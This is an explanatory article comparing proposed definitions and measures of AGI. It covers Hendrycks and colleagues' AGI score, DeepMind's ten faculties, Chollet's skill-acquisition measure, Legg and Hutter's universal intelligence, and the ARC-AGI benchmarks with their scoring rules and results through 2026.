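The rules for earning points vary a lot. In science, a system needs the top mark in two out of three subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. That mark often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take the exam. The induction test uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. A system below the human median earns nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles earns 1 point, and one at the 90th or above earns 2. The system takes the test twice, once with the puzzles in pictures and once in words, for a maximum of 4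 points. To earn the point for adaptation, a system must make no more than 14 errors in a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning.

Points in each domain are capped, so great strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in mathematics can solve competition algebra problems and do university-level calculus, and it would gain no more points by proving new theorems.

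The cutoffs can also hide progress. To earn the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, a system must, without looking anything up, give made-up answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model that cut its rate from 40 percent to 6 would still earn nothing, but a small further improvement would earn all 4 points. Similarly, in visual perception, a system earns 2 points if it is good at one of five tasks and 4 if it is good at all five, so going from one task to four earns no extra points.

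Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and often name a benchmark, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. Testers can use the best test available at the time. This is sensible, because companies can train their models on a fixed set, but two testers may use different questions and get different scores. The paper is also not quite consistent about how much a good benchmark result proves. In the discussion, Hendrycks and colleagues say they usually treat a good result as necessary but not sufficient. In the appendix, they accept many results as sufficient, including 95 percent on a set of school arithmetic problems, as long as checks find no memorization.

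### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | sound, most of images and video, half of combinations |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everywhere |
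| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | a third of fluency, all of hallucinations |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | half of perception, part of generation, all of reasoning and scanning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | phonetics, rhythm, musical judgment, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **AGI score** | **27** | **57** | |

Hendrycks and colleagues originally gave GPT-5 a total of 58. In that version, the summary table gave it 5 points for working memory, but the detailed table listed 2, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. The later version has 4 in both tables and a total of 57. They don't appear to have explained the change, but it looks like they corrected a slip rather than ran a new test.

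Of the 30-point gain, 12 points come from visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that involve more than text. The version of GPT-4 that they scored had no image or sound abilities. Most of the other 18 points come from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-4's zero for reasoning means only that it reached none of the cutoffs, not that it couldn't reason at all. The cutoff for deduction, for example, is 86 percent on a set of logic questions, which is about what people score.

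GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, in which the software sets how long the model reasons. A longer-reasoning mode might have scored higher on induction, but it would not have helped with speed, because thinking time counts against the speed score.

### The zero for long-term memory storage

GPT-5 scored zero in long-term memory storage and above zero in every other domain. Most of the memory storage tests are ordinary tasks for a person. In one, a user mentions weighing 160 pounds now instead of 155, and a week later the system has to use the new figure in a health calculation without a reminder. In others, it has to give the gist of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, recognize faces and voices it encountered earlier, or apply a data-cleaning procedure it learned the previous week. Testers have to ask in a new session, with external tools such as Internet search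 switched off.

These rules explain the zero, because a model that learns only during training or within a single session keeps nothing when the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI. They argue that a system that can't keep what it learns has to learn its surroundings again in every interaction.

The word "bottleneck" also reflects their comparison of a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, so that improving a good part does little while another is broken. On this view, even a system with an AGI score of 90 would be severely limited if the missing 10 points were all for memory storage. They regard very long inputs as a workaround that hides the lack of memory storage, and suggest that a real solution might be to add a module that keeps adjusting the model in response to experience.

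GPT-5's score of zero is convincing for stories, faces and procedures, but less so for user preferences. By 2025 ChatGPT could save notes about a user and load them into later conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether these notes count as an external tool. If they don't count as one, GPT-5 might have earned the single point for following a user's preferences over time. A score of one out of ten would have been less striking than zero, though it would have changed the total very little.

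### No scores since GPT-5

In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full AGI score for any later model, including GPT-6 Astra. The tables above therefore show how far AI had come in 2025, and later models may not have the same weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. They were probably right, but nobody has scored the newer models to confirm it.

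In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that ordinary research and engineering would be enough to close most of the remaining gap to AGI. Adam Khoja co-authored the definition, and Hendrycks contributed substantially to the essay. Khoja and Hiscott forecast a 50 percent chance of an AGI score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he did not give their scores. The choice of 95 is a little odd because the definition requires 100, and a system could reach 95 while losing half the points for memory storage.

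### Beside DeepMind's ten faculties

Both lists have ten entries, but they divide the mind differently. The table matches each of DeepMind's faculties with its closest counterpart in *A Definition of AGI*.

| DeepMind's faculty | Closest match in Hendrycks and colleagues | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | visual processing, auditory processing, reading | Hendrycks and colleagues give sight and hearing a domain each |
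| Generation | writing, image generation, voice, moving a pointer | DeepMind includes control of a body |
| Attention | no domain; parts of working memory, scanning and speed | DeepMind tests resisting distraction and noticing the unexpected |
| Learning | long-term memory storage, adaptation | DeepMind includes learning from rewards and from watching others |
| Memory | general knowledge, memory storage, memory retrieval | DeepMind includes forgetting and remembering planned actions |
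| Reasoning | on-the-spot reasoning, mathematics | DeepMind includes analogy and finding the best explanation |
| Metacognition | no domain; avoiding hallucinations comes closest | DeepMind tests knowledge of one's own abilities and confidence |
| Executive functions | working memory, planning, adaptation | DeepMind includes holding back habits and keeping to a goal |
| Problem solving | on-the-spot reasoning, mathematics | DeepMind includes scientific discovery |
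| Social cognition | no domain; theory of mind, common sense, reading faces | DeepMind includes cooperation, negotiation and persuasion |
| None; DeepMind records speed alongside every faculty | speed | Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score |

Metacognition is probably the most important gap in the older list. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system invents facts and whether it notices that a document doesn't contain the answer to a question. But a system could pass both tests and still be unable to estimate how likely its other answers are to be right. If a model reports 95 percent confidence in everything and is right 70 percent of the time, its overconfidence doesn't lower its score on their scale but should lower it a lot on DeepMind's.

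Social ability counts for little in the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that it involves several domains, because a system needs common sense to understand people's feelings and visual perception to recognize their expressions. That is true, but theory of mind is the only social ability with its own points, 2 out of 100, and nothing tests whether a system can negotiate a price or cooperate with a stranger. A system that cannot work with people could therefore come very close to a perfect score.

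Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues count speed, which DeepMind left out of its faculties partly because it depends on hardware. They followed CHC theory, which includes several kinds of speed because quick people tend to do better on many tests. As a result, a company could raise a model's AGI score by running the same model on faster chips. Up to 10 points depend directly on speed, and the 6 points for fluency also depend on it because the tasks are timed, typically at one minute.

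The two lists probably differ partly because psychologists arrived at them in different ways. Factor analysis works on differences between people. If nearly every adult can do something about equally well, that ability barely affects the correlations, no matter how important it is. Burnell and colleagues relied more on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal an ability that everyone shares. It makes sense to ignore shared abilities when comparing people with each other, but they may be the ones most worth checking when judging a machine.

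The list by Hendrycks and colleagues has gaps in metacognition, attention and social skills. These gaps largely support the criticism by Burnell and colleagues that earlier efforts lack breadth, although Hendrycks and colleagues never claimed that their list was exhaustive.

DeepMind's other complaint, that the paper lacks proper comparisons with people, is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues did not give their tests to a sample of people. Some of their cutoffs come from human results, such as the percentiles for Raven's matrices and the error rate of people transcribing speech (5.83 percent for clear recordings). Others are round numbers given without a human score for comparison, such as 80 percent on each of five tests of visual reasoning. For speed, a system has to match the average well-educated adult, but the paper doesn't report how fast that adult is.

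Nobody knows what a well-educated adult would score, but it would almost certainly be less than 100. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile, which about nine in ten people do not reach. Full marks in mathematics require multivariable calculus. Three points are for generating images and short videos, including realistic ones, which no person can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations, saying that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. This is a much higher standard than their one-sentence definition suggests. A system could match a typical graduate in every respect and still fall well short of AGI on the scale.

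DeepMind's proposal would avoid this problem because it starts from the scores of real people. But Burnell and colleagues had not scored any systems when they made the complaint, and readers of the older paper can at least argue about particular results.

### Weights, items and graders

The most common objection is to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, compares a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage with one that scores 90 percent on knowledge and zero on speed. Equal weighting treats the two the same. Reynolds argues that their failures are very different, because a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence, while a slow one doesn't.

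Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on other tests well, which might justify giving it more weight, but they point out that it may not predict performance as well in AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also accept that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten results with it. Other researchers have rescored the same results with formulas that penalize uneven scores.

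GPT-5's score depends on the choice of weights. If memory storage counted three times as much as each of the other domains, the score would fall from 57 to about 48, and if mathematics did instead, it would rise to about 64. But the weights don't affect the definition, because a system that earns every point scores 100 percent under any weights. Reynolds's objection is therefore a good one against using the AGI score to measure how far a system is from AGI, and against any threshold below 100, such as Khoja's 95, but not against the claim that a system with every point is an AGI.

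The weights inside the domains have received less attention and are harder to defend. Recognizing speech is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1, so a system gains four times as much from transcribing noisy recordings well as from being able to organize a trip across Europe. Not knowing which abilities matter is a reason to weight them equally, but it doesn't justify this difference.

The choice of items is also open to criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. The knowledge tests rely heavily on American exams, and some items reflect narrower tastes, such as a question about the map of the video game *Super Metroid*. A well-educated adult in Nairobi or Seoul might fail several items for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Many of the named benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on them. To address this, Hendrycks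 and colleagues propose rephrasing questions or using similar new ones, and the Raven's puzzles are private.

A reader of AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Khoja and Hiscott's essay, objected that the definition pays too little attention to earlier work with better experimental methods, particularly ADeLe. ADeLe rates questions by the abilities they require, as Prunty and colleagues later did. The objection is fair with regard to precision, because a cutoff shows only whether a system passed, not where it starts to fail.

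*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates CHC theory, which psychologists developed without aiming to judge AI, from the later choices about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the results. Hendrycks and colleagues made those choices and need to disclose them, however solid the theory is. They appear to have graded GPT-4 and GPT-5 themselves. They report points for each small ability, but not the systems' answers, the number of attempts or the names of the graders. Some points also depend on a grader's judgment, such as whether a synthetic voice sounds natural.

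Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the descriptions are clear enough for anyone to grade a system, publish a rival estimate and let readers decide whose judgment is reasonable. This would be a good safeguard if people used it. Jensen Huang's announcement in September 2026 that AGI had arrived was an obvious occasion to score Astra. Marcus, whose name is on the definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", but gave no AGI score himself. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from a consulting firm, accuses Marcus of having moved on to ten other requirements he set out in a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. That may be unfair, since a bet about particular feats need not be a definition of AGI.

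## Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns new skills

François Chollet thinks that awarding points for what a system can already do, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, measures the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), written while he was at Google, he argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that the skills themselves are only the result. He would leave reading and writing out of a test for general AI, because a system that learns efficiently should have no trouble picking them up. He also advised against using psychologists' lists of abilities as a strict template for testing AI, which is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues later did with CHC theory.

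### Why skill is not enough

If a person plays chess very well, we can safely infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used a more general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue, because its programmers supplied the skill. Chollet thinks that the intelligence in such a case belongs to the engineers, and that their program is no more intelligent than the paper someone writes a proof on.

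In his view, developers can raise a program's skill in two ways, with built-in knowledge or with training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. With unlimited data, this crude program could play any video game well, but its data for one game would be useless in another. Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

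Intelligence tests made for people don't solve this problem. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in such tests. A developer who has seen the puzzles can work out the method and write it into the program, so the test measures the developer's intelligence. Chollet concludes that a test's tasks must be new to both the system and its developers.

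Chollet has no objection to measuring skill when skill is all we want. If you need a machine that only plays chess, you can judge it by its chess results. But those results show very little about how it would handle a task that nobody planned for, and AGI is supposed to handle many such tasks.

### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how different the test was from the training. In simplified form:

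intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The *scope* is the set of tasks that matter and that the system can learn. *Value* is how much we care about each task, so for humanlike intelligence, a task irrelevant to people has a value of zero. To define the other terms, Chollet imagines the shortest program that performs a given task well enough.

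- *Priors* are the share of that program that the system already contains before training. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing Roman history barely lowers a system's score for learning chess.
- *Experience* is the amount of useful new information the system receives during training, relative to the length of the program. Repeating a lesson adds nothing for a quick learner who has already absorbed it, but it does add to the total for a slow learner who still needs it.
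- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the program that is still missing when we have both the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. Chollet's wording describes it as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which is what his argument needs.

Chollet illustrates the last term, generalization difficulty, with numbers on a line. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits labels positive numbers "true" and all others "false". This rule fails if the system is then tested on −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the simplest rule had continued to work, the generalization difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have added nothing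 to the system's intelligence, however well it performed.

Suppose three systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and all reach a skill of 0.8. The value of the game is 1.

| System | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.4 |
| System with most of the strategy built in | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.08 |

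A tournament would rank the three systems equally. By Chollet's formula, the quick learner is twice as intelligent as the slow one and ten times as intelligent as the third, whose developers did most of the work. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through. Courses that don't lead to sufficient skill contribute nothing, which lowers the score of a system that learns the game only some of the time.

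Nobody can calculate this figure for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet hoped researchers would find usable approximations. The formula also leaves out computing power, time and energy, which he lists as possible additions.

Chollet does not present his definition as the only true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer reply, praises the definition but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. That doubt seems right, because a retired judge who learns slowly may still give wise advice, and most of us would call that intelligence too.

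### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Twelve years earlier, Legg and Hutter had proposed the measure that Genewein and colleagues now use to ground their definition of AGI. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

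Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, such as a game, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it, which is never more than 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could in principle simulate. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but an intelligent player would eventually notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

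K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next, although a complicated formula fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58.

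K cannot be calculated exactly either. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

Chollet's main objection is that intelligence has no single absolute scale. He thinks human intelligence is as specialized as the human body, which can climb mountains and swim across lakes but would not survive long on Venus. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. So Chollet would compare two systems only on tasks that both can learn, and would judge general AI on tasks that matter to people.

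The two formulas also treat prior knowledge differently. Legg and Hutter agree that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, but their formula gives full credit for it and subtracts nothing for what the agent knew at the start. Nobody can prepare an agent for infinitely many environments, but the simplest ones carry most of the weight in the formula, and a developer could prepare an agent for some of those.

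If AGI means matching the range of human abilities, Chollet's objection is good. But his approach has a drawback: someone has to decide which tasks count and how much, a choice he admits is subjective.

### Core knowledge and the grid puzzles

A fair comparison between people and machines also requires both to start with similar knowledge. Chollet took his list of permitted knowledge from *core knowledge*, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans are born with. It has four parts:

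- objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact;
- some objects are agents that pursue goals;
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted;
- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

A test based on innate knowledge should not require understanding language, recognizing a picture of a cat or even knowing what an arrow means, since people have to learn all of those. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists have not settled exactly what is innate, and that his puzzles may not capture it correctly.

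The puzzles, which he called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consist of colored grids. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, each with an input grid and the correct output grid. The test taker then gets a new input and has to produce the output without being told the rule.

In one of Chollet's puzzles, the input contains the beginning of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. We could solve it like this:

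1. Compare the first input with its output. The original line and the obstacle are still there, but some cells have changed color.
2. Notice that the new cells continue the line, so the line seems to have grown.
3. Follow it to the obstacle, where it changes direction like a bouncing ball.
4. Check this rule against the other examples, and change it if it does not fit them all.
5. Apply it to the new grid, choosing the size of the output and the color of every cell.

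A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Solving the puzzle requires knowing that objects affect each other by contact, and some basic geometry, but nothing a person would have learned at school.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 puzzles: 400 for practice, 400 for public testing and 200 that Chollet kept private. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. Chollet reported that people could solve most of them on the first try, but he had not yet tested a proper sample.

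ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles are harder to solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules, and many of them combine several rules. About 400 people took part in the human study, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that people can solve every puzzle without training. This is sometimes shortened to "humans score 100 percent", which is misleading because a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

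### The scores from 2020 to 2026

In the first public contest, in 2020, no system based on deep learning (training large neural networks on data) scored above 1 percent. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles when researchers asked it directly for the answers. By July 2024, the best contest entry had passed 40 percent.

On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7 percent within the cost limit and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a research review on a personal blog, objects that using so much computing is not an efficient way to acquire a skill. The objection is fair under the contests' rules, which limit computing. But Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information, so o3's computing bill would not lower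 its score. The differences in cost that the formula leaves out can be large. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found systems with similar accuracy whose cost-efficiency differed by a factor of more than 1,000.

ARC-AGI-2 brought scores down again. In the 2025 contest, NVARC placed first among 1,455 teams with a score of 24.03 percent, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize describes NVARC's system as a combination of models that relied heavily on artificial practice puzzles. It also used *test-time training*, in which a model adjusts itself to the examples in each new puzzle before answering. Chollet had tried to design puzzles for which developers could not easily generate more training data, because enough data can raise a system's score without making it any more efficient at learning new skills. NVARC's success suggests that developers can still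 raise scores this way.

Systems outside the contest, which had fewer limits on cost, scored higher. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 percent, and a system from the company Poetiq reached 54 percent. Poetiq's software directs a commercial model to write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that one observer doubted this approach would help with real work. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was general.

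A year later, contest entries had beaten all of these scores. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize released results in which Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 percent on the private puzzles. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85 percent, the target for the contest's main prize. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, entries had no internet access during the test and were allowed two guesses per grid. Winners also had to publish their code.

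Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test, but does not explain how Chen's system worked. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a top-ranked entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. The entry uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compressed to run on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of the model work separately on a puzzle. Each copy writes a program to turn the input grids into the output grids and tests it on the examples. Another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than one new idea.

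This is close to Chollet's 2019 suggestion that a solver might generate candidate programs, keep the best and use them to produce the answers. But he imagined a special programming language with core knowledge built in, whereas Frieder's system starts with a language model whose training gave it far more knowledge than a newborn has. Chollet had written that systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, a rule that would exclude almost all the language models on the leaderboards.

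Chen's 91.25 percent is the share of test grids solved. It doesn't measure intelligence by Chollet's formula, because nobody has worked out the priors or the generalization difficulty. The score does show that AI can now solve most of these puzzles cheaply without having seen them, which most researchers would not have expected in 2020.

### Does one kind of puzzle measure general intelligence?

Many critics object that the puzzles cover too little. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that they may measure a talent for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet describes ARC as a test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence". This ability would fall mainly under reasoning, one of the ten faculties on DeepMind's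 list. Chollet considers ARC similar to Raven's matrices, which count for only 4 of the 100 points in the AGI score.

Some small, specialized systems support the objection. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated each puzzle as turning one image into another and trained a vision model from scratch on ARC data alone. The model could solve puzzles it had not seen. In the 2026 contest, a model with only 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, well above the previous year's winning score on the private set. Such a score can't be good evidence of general ability if a system that can only solve grid puzzles can get it.

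The tests also cover only a small part of learning, even though learning is central to the definition. As *PotARCin* (2026) explains, the "experience" in an ARC puzzle is the handful of examples, and the "skill" is the rule the system infers from them. The system doesn't have to remember that rule for the next puzzle. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tries to measure learning over a longer period by giving systems a stream of puzzles. In its first results on ARC-AGI-2, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro used 37 percent less effort on puzzles it had met before than with its memory wiped, but no less on new ones. It seems to have remembered particular puzzles without getting better at puzzles in general.

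In 2019 Chollet suggested that a machine as good as people at ARC could also be taught a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, because people's results on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at all sorts of mental work. But he had rejected the same inference for chess, where skill shows general ability in people but not in machines. He called his claim about ARC "highly speculative" and compared it with earlier hopes that progress in computer chess would lead to broader abilities.

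His later position is easier to defend. When o3's score came out, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to achieving AGI. He thought AGI would have arrived only when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, solving the puzzles is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, just as passing an eye test is necessary but not sufficient for a driver's license.

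This answers the objection that the test is too narrow, because a test that can only rule systems out doesn't need to cover everything. It is less clear how large a gap must be to rule a system out. Chen's system missed about 9 percent of the grids, and if at least two people could solve each puzzle, those misses might count as a gap. But a typical person would miss some puzzles too, and the system should be compared with one person rather than with everyone in a group of 400 combined. The misses alone therefore don't show that the system falls below ordinary human ability.

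ARC Prize has stopped using ARC-AGI-2 in its official contests. It plans to follow the game-based ARC-AGI-3 with a fourth version in early 2027, whose tasks will require new ideas.

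## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

On March 25, 2026, eight days after DeepMind announced its ten faculties, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Unlike someone solving a grid puzzle, the player must gather evidence by acting and must also work out what counts as winning.

The benchmark's 135 games include 25 public ones, 55 for testing companies' models, and 55 for ARC Prize's own competition, according to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The two private sets are harder than the public one and deliberately unlike it, so that practice on the public games helps less. The designers relied on the same core knowledge as Chollet's puzzles and avoided even conventions such as green meaning "go".

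### One game as a player meets it

In the game cd82, as in all the others, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or both. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* explains how cd82 works, and a player might solve it like this:

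1. Try the keys. One of them turns a container, and another pours paint.
2. Notice the picture in the top left corner and guess that the goal is to copy it.
3. Work out that the container's position determines which side gets the paint.
4. Plan the turns and pours that will reproduce the picture, and carry them out.
5. Use the same rules on the next level, which is harder. There are six levels in all.

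ARC Prize says the games test four abilities. It does not connect them with DeepMind's list, but we can match them roughly.

| Ability | What the player does | Closest DeepMind faculties |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | gets information by acting | learning, attention |
| Modeling | turns observations into rules that predict what will happen | reasoning, learning |
| Goal-setting | decides what to aim for | executive functions, problem solving |
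| Planning and execution | finds actions that reach the goal, and corrects mistakes | executive functions, generation |

The games test a broader range of abilities than the grid puzzles, which mainly test reasoning. But players never have to cooperate, negotiate or use language, and they don't need to remember anything from one game to the next. The result is also a single score, so you can't tell from a low one which of the four abilities is weak. DeepMind's protocol would use separate tasks for each ability.

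### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the system's actions with the human baseline:

level score = (human baseline / system's actions)²

Suppose the baseline for a level is 10 actions.

- A system that takes 10 actions scores (10/10)² = 100 percent.
- A system that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25 percent.
- A system that takes 50 scores (10/50)² = 4 percent.

The technical report gives the example of a system that takes 100 actions and scores 1 percent. That can't happen in the official tests, because ARC Prize stops a system at five times the baseline, which would be 50 actions here.

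A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115 percent on a level. The formula in the technical report would allow 132 percent, because it applies the limit before squaring, but the accompanying text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115. A system reaches this limit with about 7 percent fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score.

Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last and add up to 21. If a system matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the second and third, and gets no further, its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 21, or about 11 percent, although it completed half the levels. The overall score is the average over all games. No game can contribute more than 100 percent, but a very good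 result on one level can make up for a poor one on another level of the same game.

Actions are a rough measure of what Chollet's formula calls experience. The score doesn't adjust for the formula's other main input, prior knowledge, so a company that trained its model on thousands of similar games would get full credit for the result. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones. The score also doesn't count moves that a model considers but doesn't make, so a model can consider thousands before each action without penalty.

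### What "humans score 100 percent" means

ARC Prize tested people in 90-minute sessions at a center in San Francisco and paid them at least $115 each, plus $5 for each game they completed. Participants got no instructions and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

So the launch slogan, "Humans score 100%", is misleading in the same way as it was for ARC-AGI-2. It means only that at least two people completed each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the others. Players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried the game r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35, in which gravity sometimes pulls the player upward.

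Some of these failures were probably due to impatience. Half of all unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although people had at least 20, and the $5 bonus gave people a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one. Other attempts nearly succeeded, including those of four people who completed eight of the nine levels in bp35.

The full slogan was "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%", but The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the two figures were not on the same scale. The first is the share of games that at least two people completed, while the second also depends on how many actions the system took. The original baseline was also demanding, because it was the second-best result among about ten people.

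In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median of the people who completed the level, and raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent. It explained that under the old baseline one lucky choice could matter too much, and that a person who excelled at every level but one could still score below 100 percent. Scores rose by about half a percentage point.

A user of the LessWrong forum, momom2, read the technical report and called the comparison "basically p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the result you want. People who fail a level still don't affect its baseline, and where only two people completed a level, the slower of the two sets the baseline.

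Critics are right about the slogan, but the scoring did not create the gap between people and AI in March. A system that completed only the easy first level of every six-level game, taking twice as many actions as the baseline, would have scored 1.2 percent. The best models scored less than that, so they were failing at almost everything.

### From under 1 percent to 81 percent

Reports of the launch give different scores for the best AI system. The 0.26 percent in the slogan belonged to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder. The technical report of April 20 uses the new baseline and ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 percent. It gives Gemini 0.40 percent and GPT-5.4 0.20 percent. The new baseline is never harder than the old one, so something else must also have changed to lower GPT-5.4's score.

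The table shows the best scores in ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write.

| 2026 | Best model | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 |

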